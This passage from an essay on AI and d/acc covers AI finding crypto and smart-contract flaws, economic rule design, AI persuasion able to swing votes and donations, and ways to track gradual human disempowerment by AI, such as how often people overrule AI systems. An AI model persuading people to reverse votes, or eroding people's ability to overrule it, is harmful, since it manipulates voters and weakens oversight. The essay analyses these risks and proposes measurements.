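Proofs about cryptography also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. On 8 October, Buterin warned that within two years AI could seriously weaken lattice-based cryptography, a family of supposedly quantum-resistant methods. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years* quotes him as saying there might be weaknesses that people are "simply not smart enough to discover but bots soon will be". He prefers signatures that rely only on hash functions, which have less mathematical structure to exploit. His warning limits his earlier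 optimism, because AI may prove a program correct and also break the assumption on which the proof rests.

### Giving defenders the same models

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to search for flaws before any money is at risk. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, one agent run cost $1.22 on average, which almost any developer could afford. Repeating the search can catch flaws that a single run misses. If a contract has five flaws and each search has an 80% chance of finding any given one, a single search finds all five only about a third of the time. Five independent searches together find all five 99.8% of the time.

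Searches by the same model are not really independent, though. A flaw too subtle for this year's model will probably survive every search, and attackers can search again with next year's. Developers can respond by repairing software they can change, but a frozen contract has to withstand every future model with its current code. Formal proof is therefore most valuable for contracts nobody can alter, and developers have a reason to keep such contracts small. Buterin similarly wants a small, thoroughly verified core to protect users when less important software fails.

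Defenders also need access to the best models before attackers get it. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations through Project Glasswing. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected comparable models to become widely available within six to twelve months. Early access gave some defenders time to prepare, but one company chose which ones, an arrangement that supporters of d/acc would normally call a chokepoint.

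### Economic rules and persuasion

Verification can also improve economic rules. If a designer of quadratic funding tried to prove that nobody gains by splitting a donation, the attempt would fail and reveal that the system is vulnerable to false identities. A proof could guarantee that a voting contract ignores recently borrowed tokens. But proving that a market works as designed would not stop a superior trader from winning in it.

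Giving every trader an AI model narrows the gap between them only if the models are about equally good. If only the fastest or most accurate participant is rewarded, the owner of the best model still wins. Batch pricing, caps on rewards and taxes can reduce what participants gain from superior ability, and designers can apply these measures to everyone alike. But designers must still choose how much inequality is acceptable, and they can't derive that from the principle of neutrality.

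None of the three replies offers much protection against persuasion. Nobody can write a theorem that separates a good argument from a manipulative one, so there is no proof or program to check. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

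A secret ballot makes votes hard to buy but doesn't stop anyone from changing voters' minds. If a vote stands at 5,200 to 4,800, an AI system can reverse the result by persuading 201 members of the majority, or about 4%. Quadratic funding is even more sensitive to persuasion. If an AI system talks 100 real people into giving $1 each, the project earns the same $9,900 subsidy as the impostor did. Neither an identity check nor a search for bribes would detect this. An AI assistant could warn its user about false claims, but the user would have to trust the assistant, and a message can persuade without making false claims.

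### Measurements that would settle it

For code, researchers could run each year's best model on the same collection of audited contracts and count the flaws that earlier models had missed. That count should fall toward zero if Mozilla is right, in a view Buterin cites, that software has a limited number of defects and defenders can now find them all. If each generation of models finds as many new flaws as the last, frozen contracts without proofs will remain vulnerable. Comparing the share of deposits stolen from formally verified contracts with the share stolen from similar unverified ones would show how much the proofs reduce theft.

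An experiment on economic rules could have groups trade or divide a budget using real money, with each group using a model of different strength. Repeating it with a wider gap between the models would show whether the weakest group's share levels off or falls toward zero. If the share shrank under a rule that favored the fastest trader but held steady under batch pricing, designers could address the problem by changing the rule, without excluding anyone.

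To study persuasion, researchers could expose voters to a persuasive AI system, give a random half of them their own AI assistant, and compare the two groups' votes a month later. The assistant should be weaker than the persuasive system, since most people won't have the best model.

Detecting gradual disempowerment would require records kept over many years. Useful records would include the share of income that goes to people who own no AI systems, the share of stake and votes that AI systems manage, and how often people overrule those systems. People may rarely overrule the systems because their advice is good, so organizations could occasionally reverse an AI system's decision on purpose to see whether they can still carry out the alternative.
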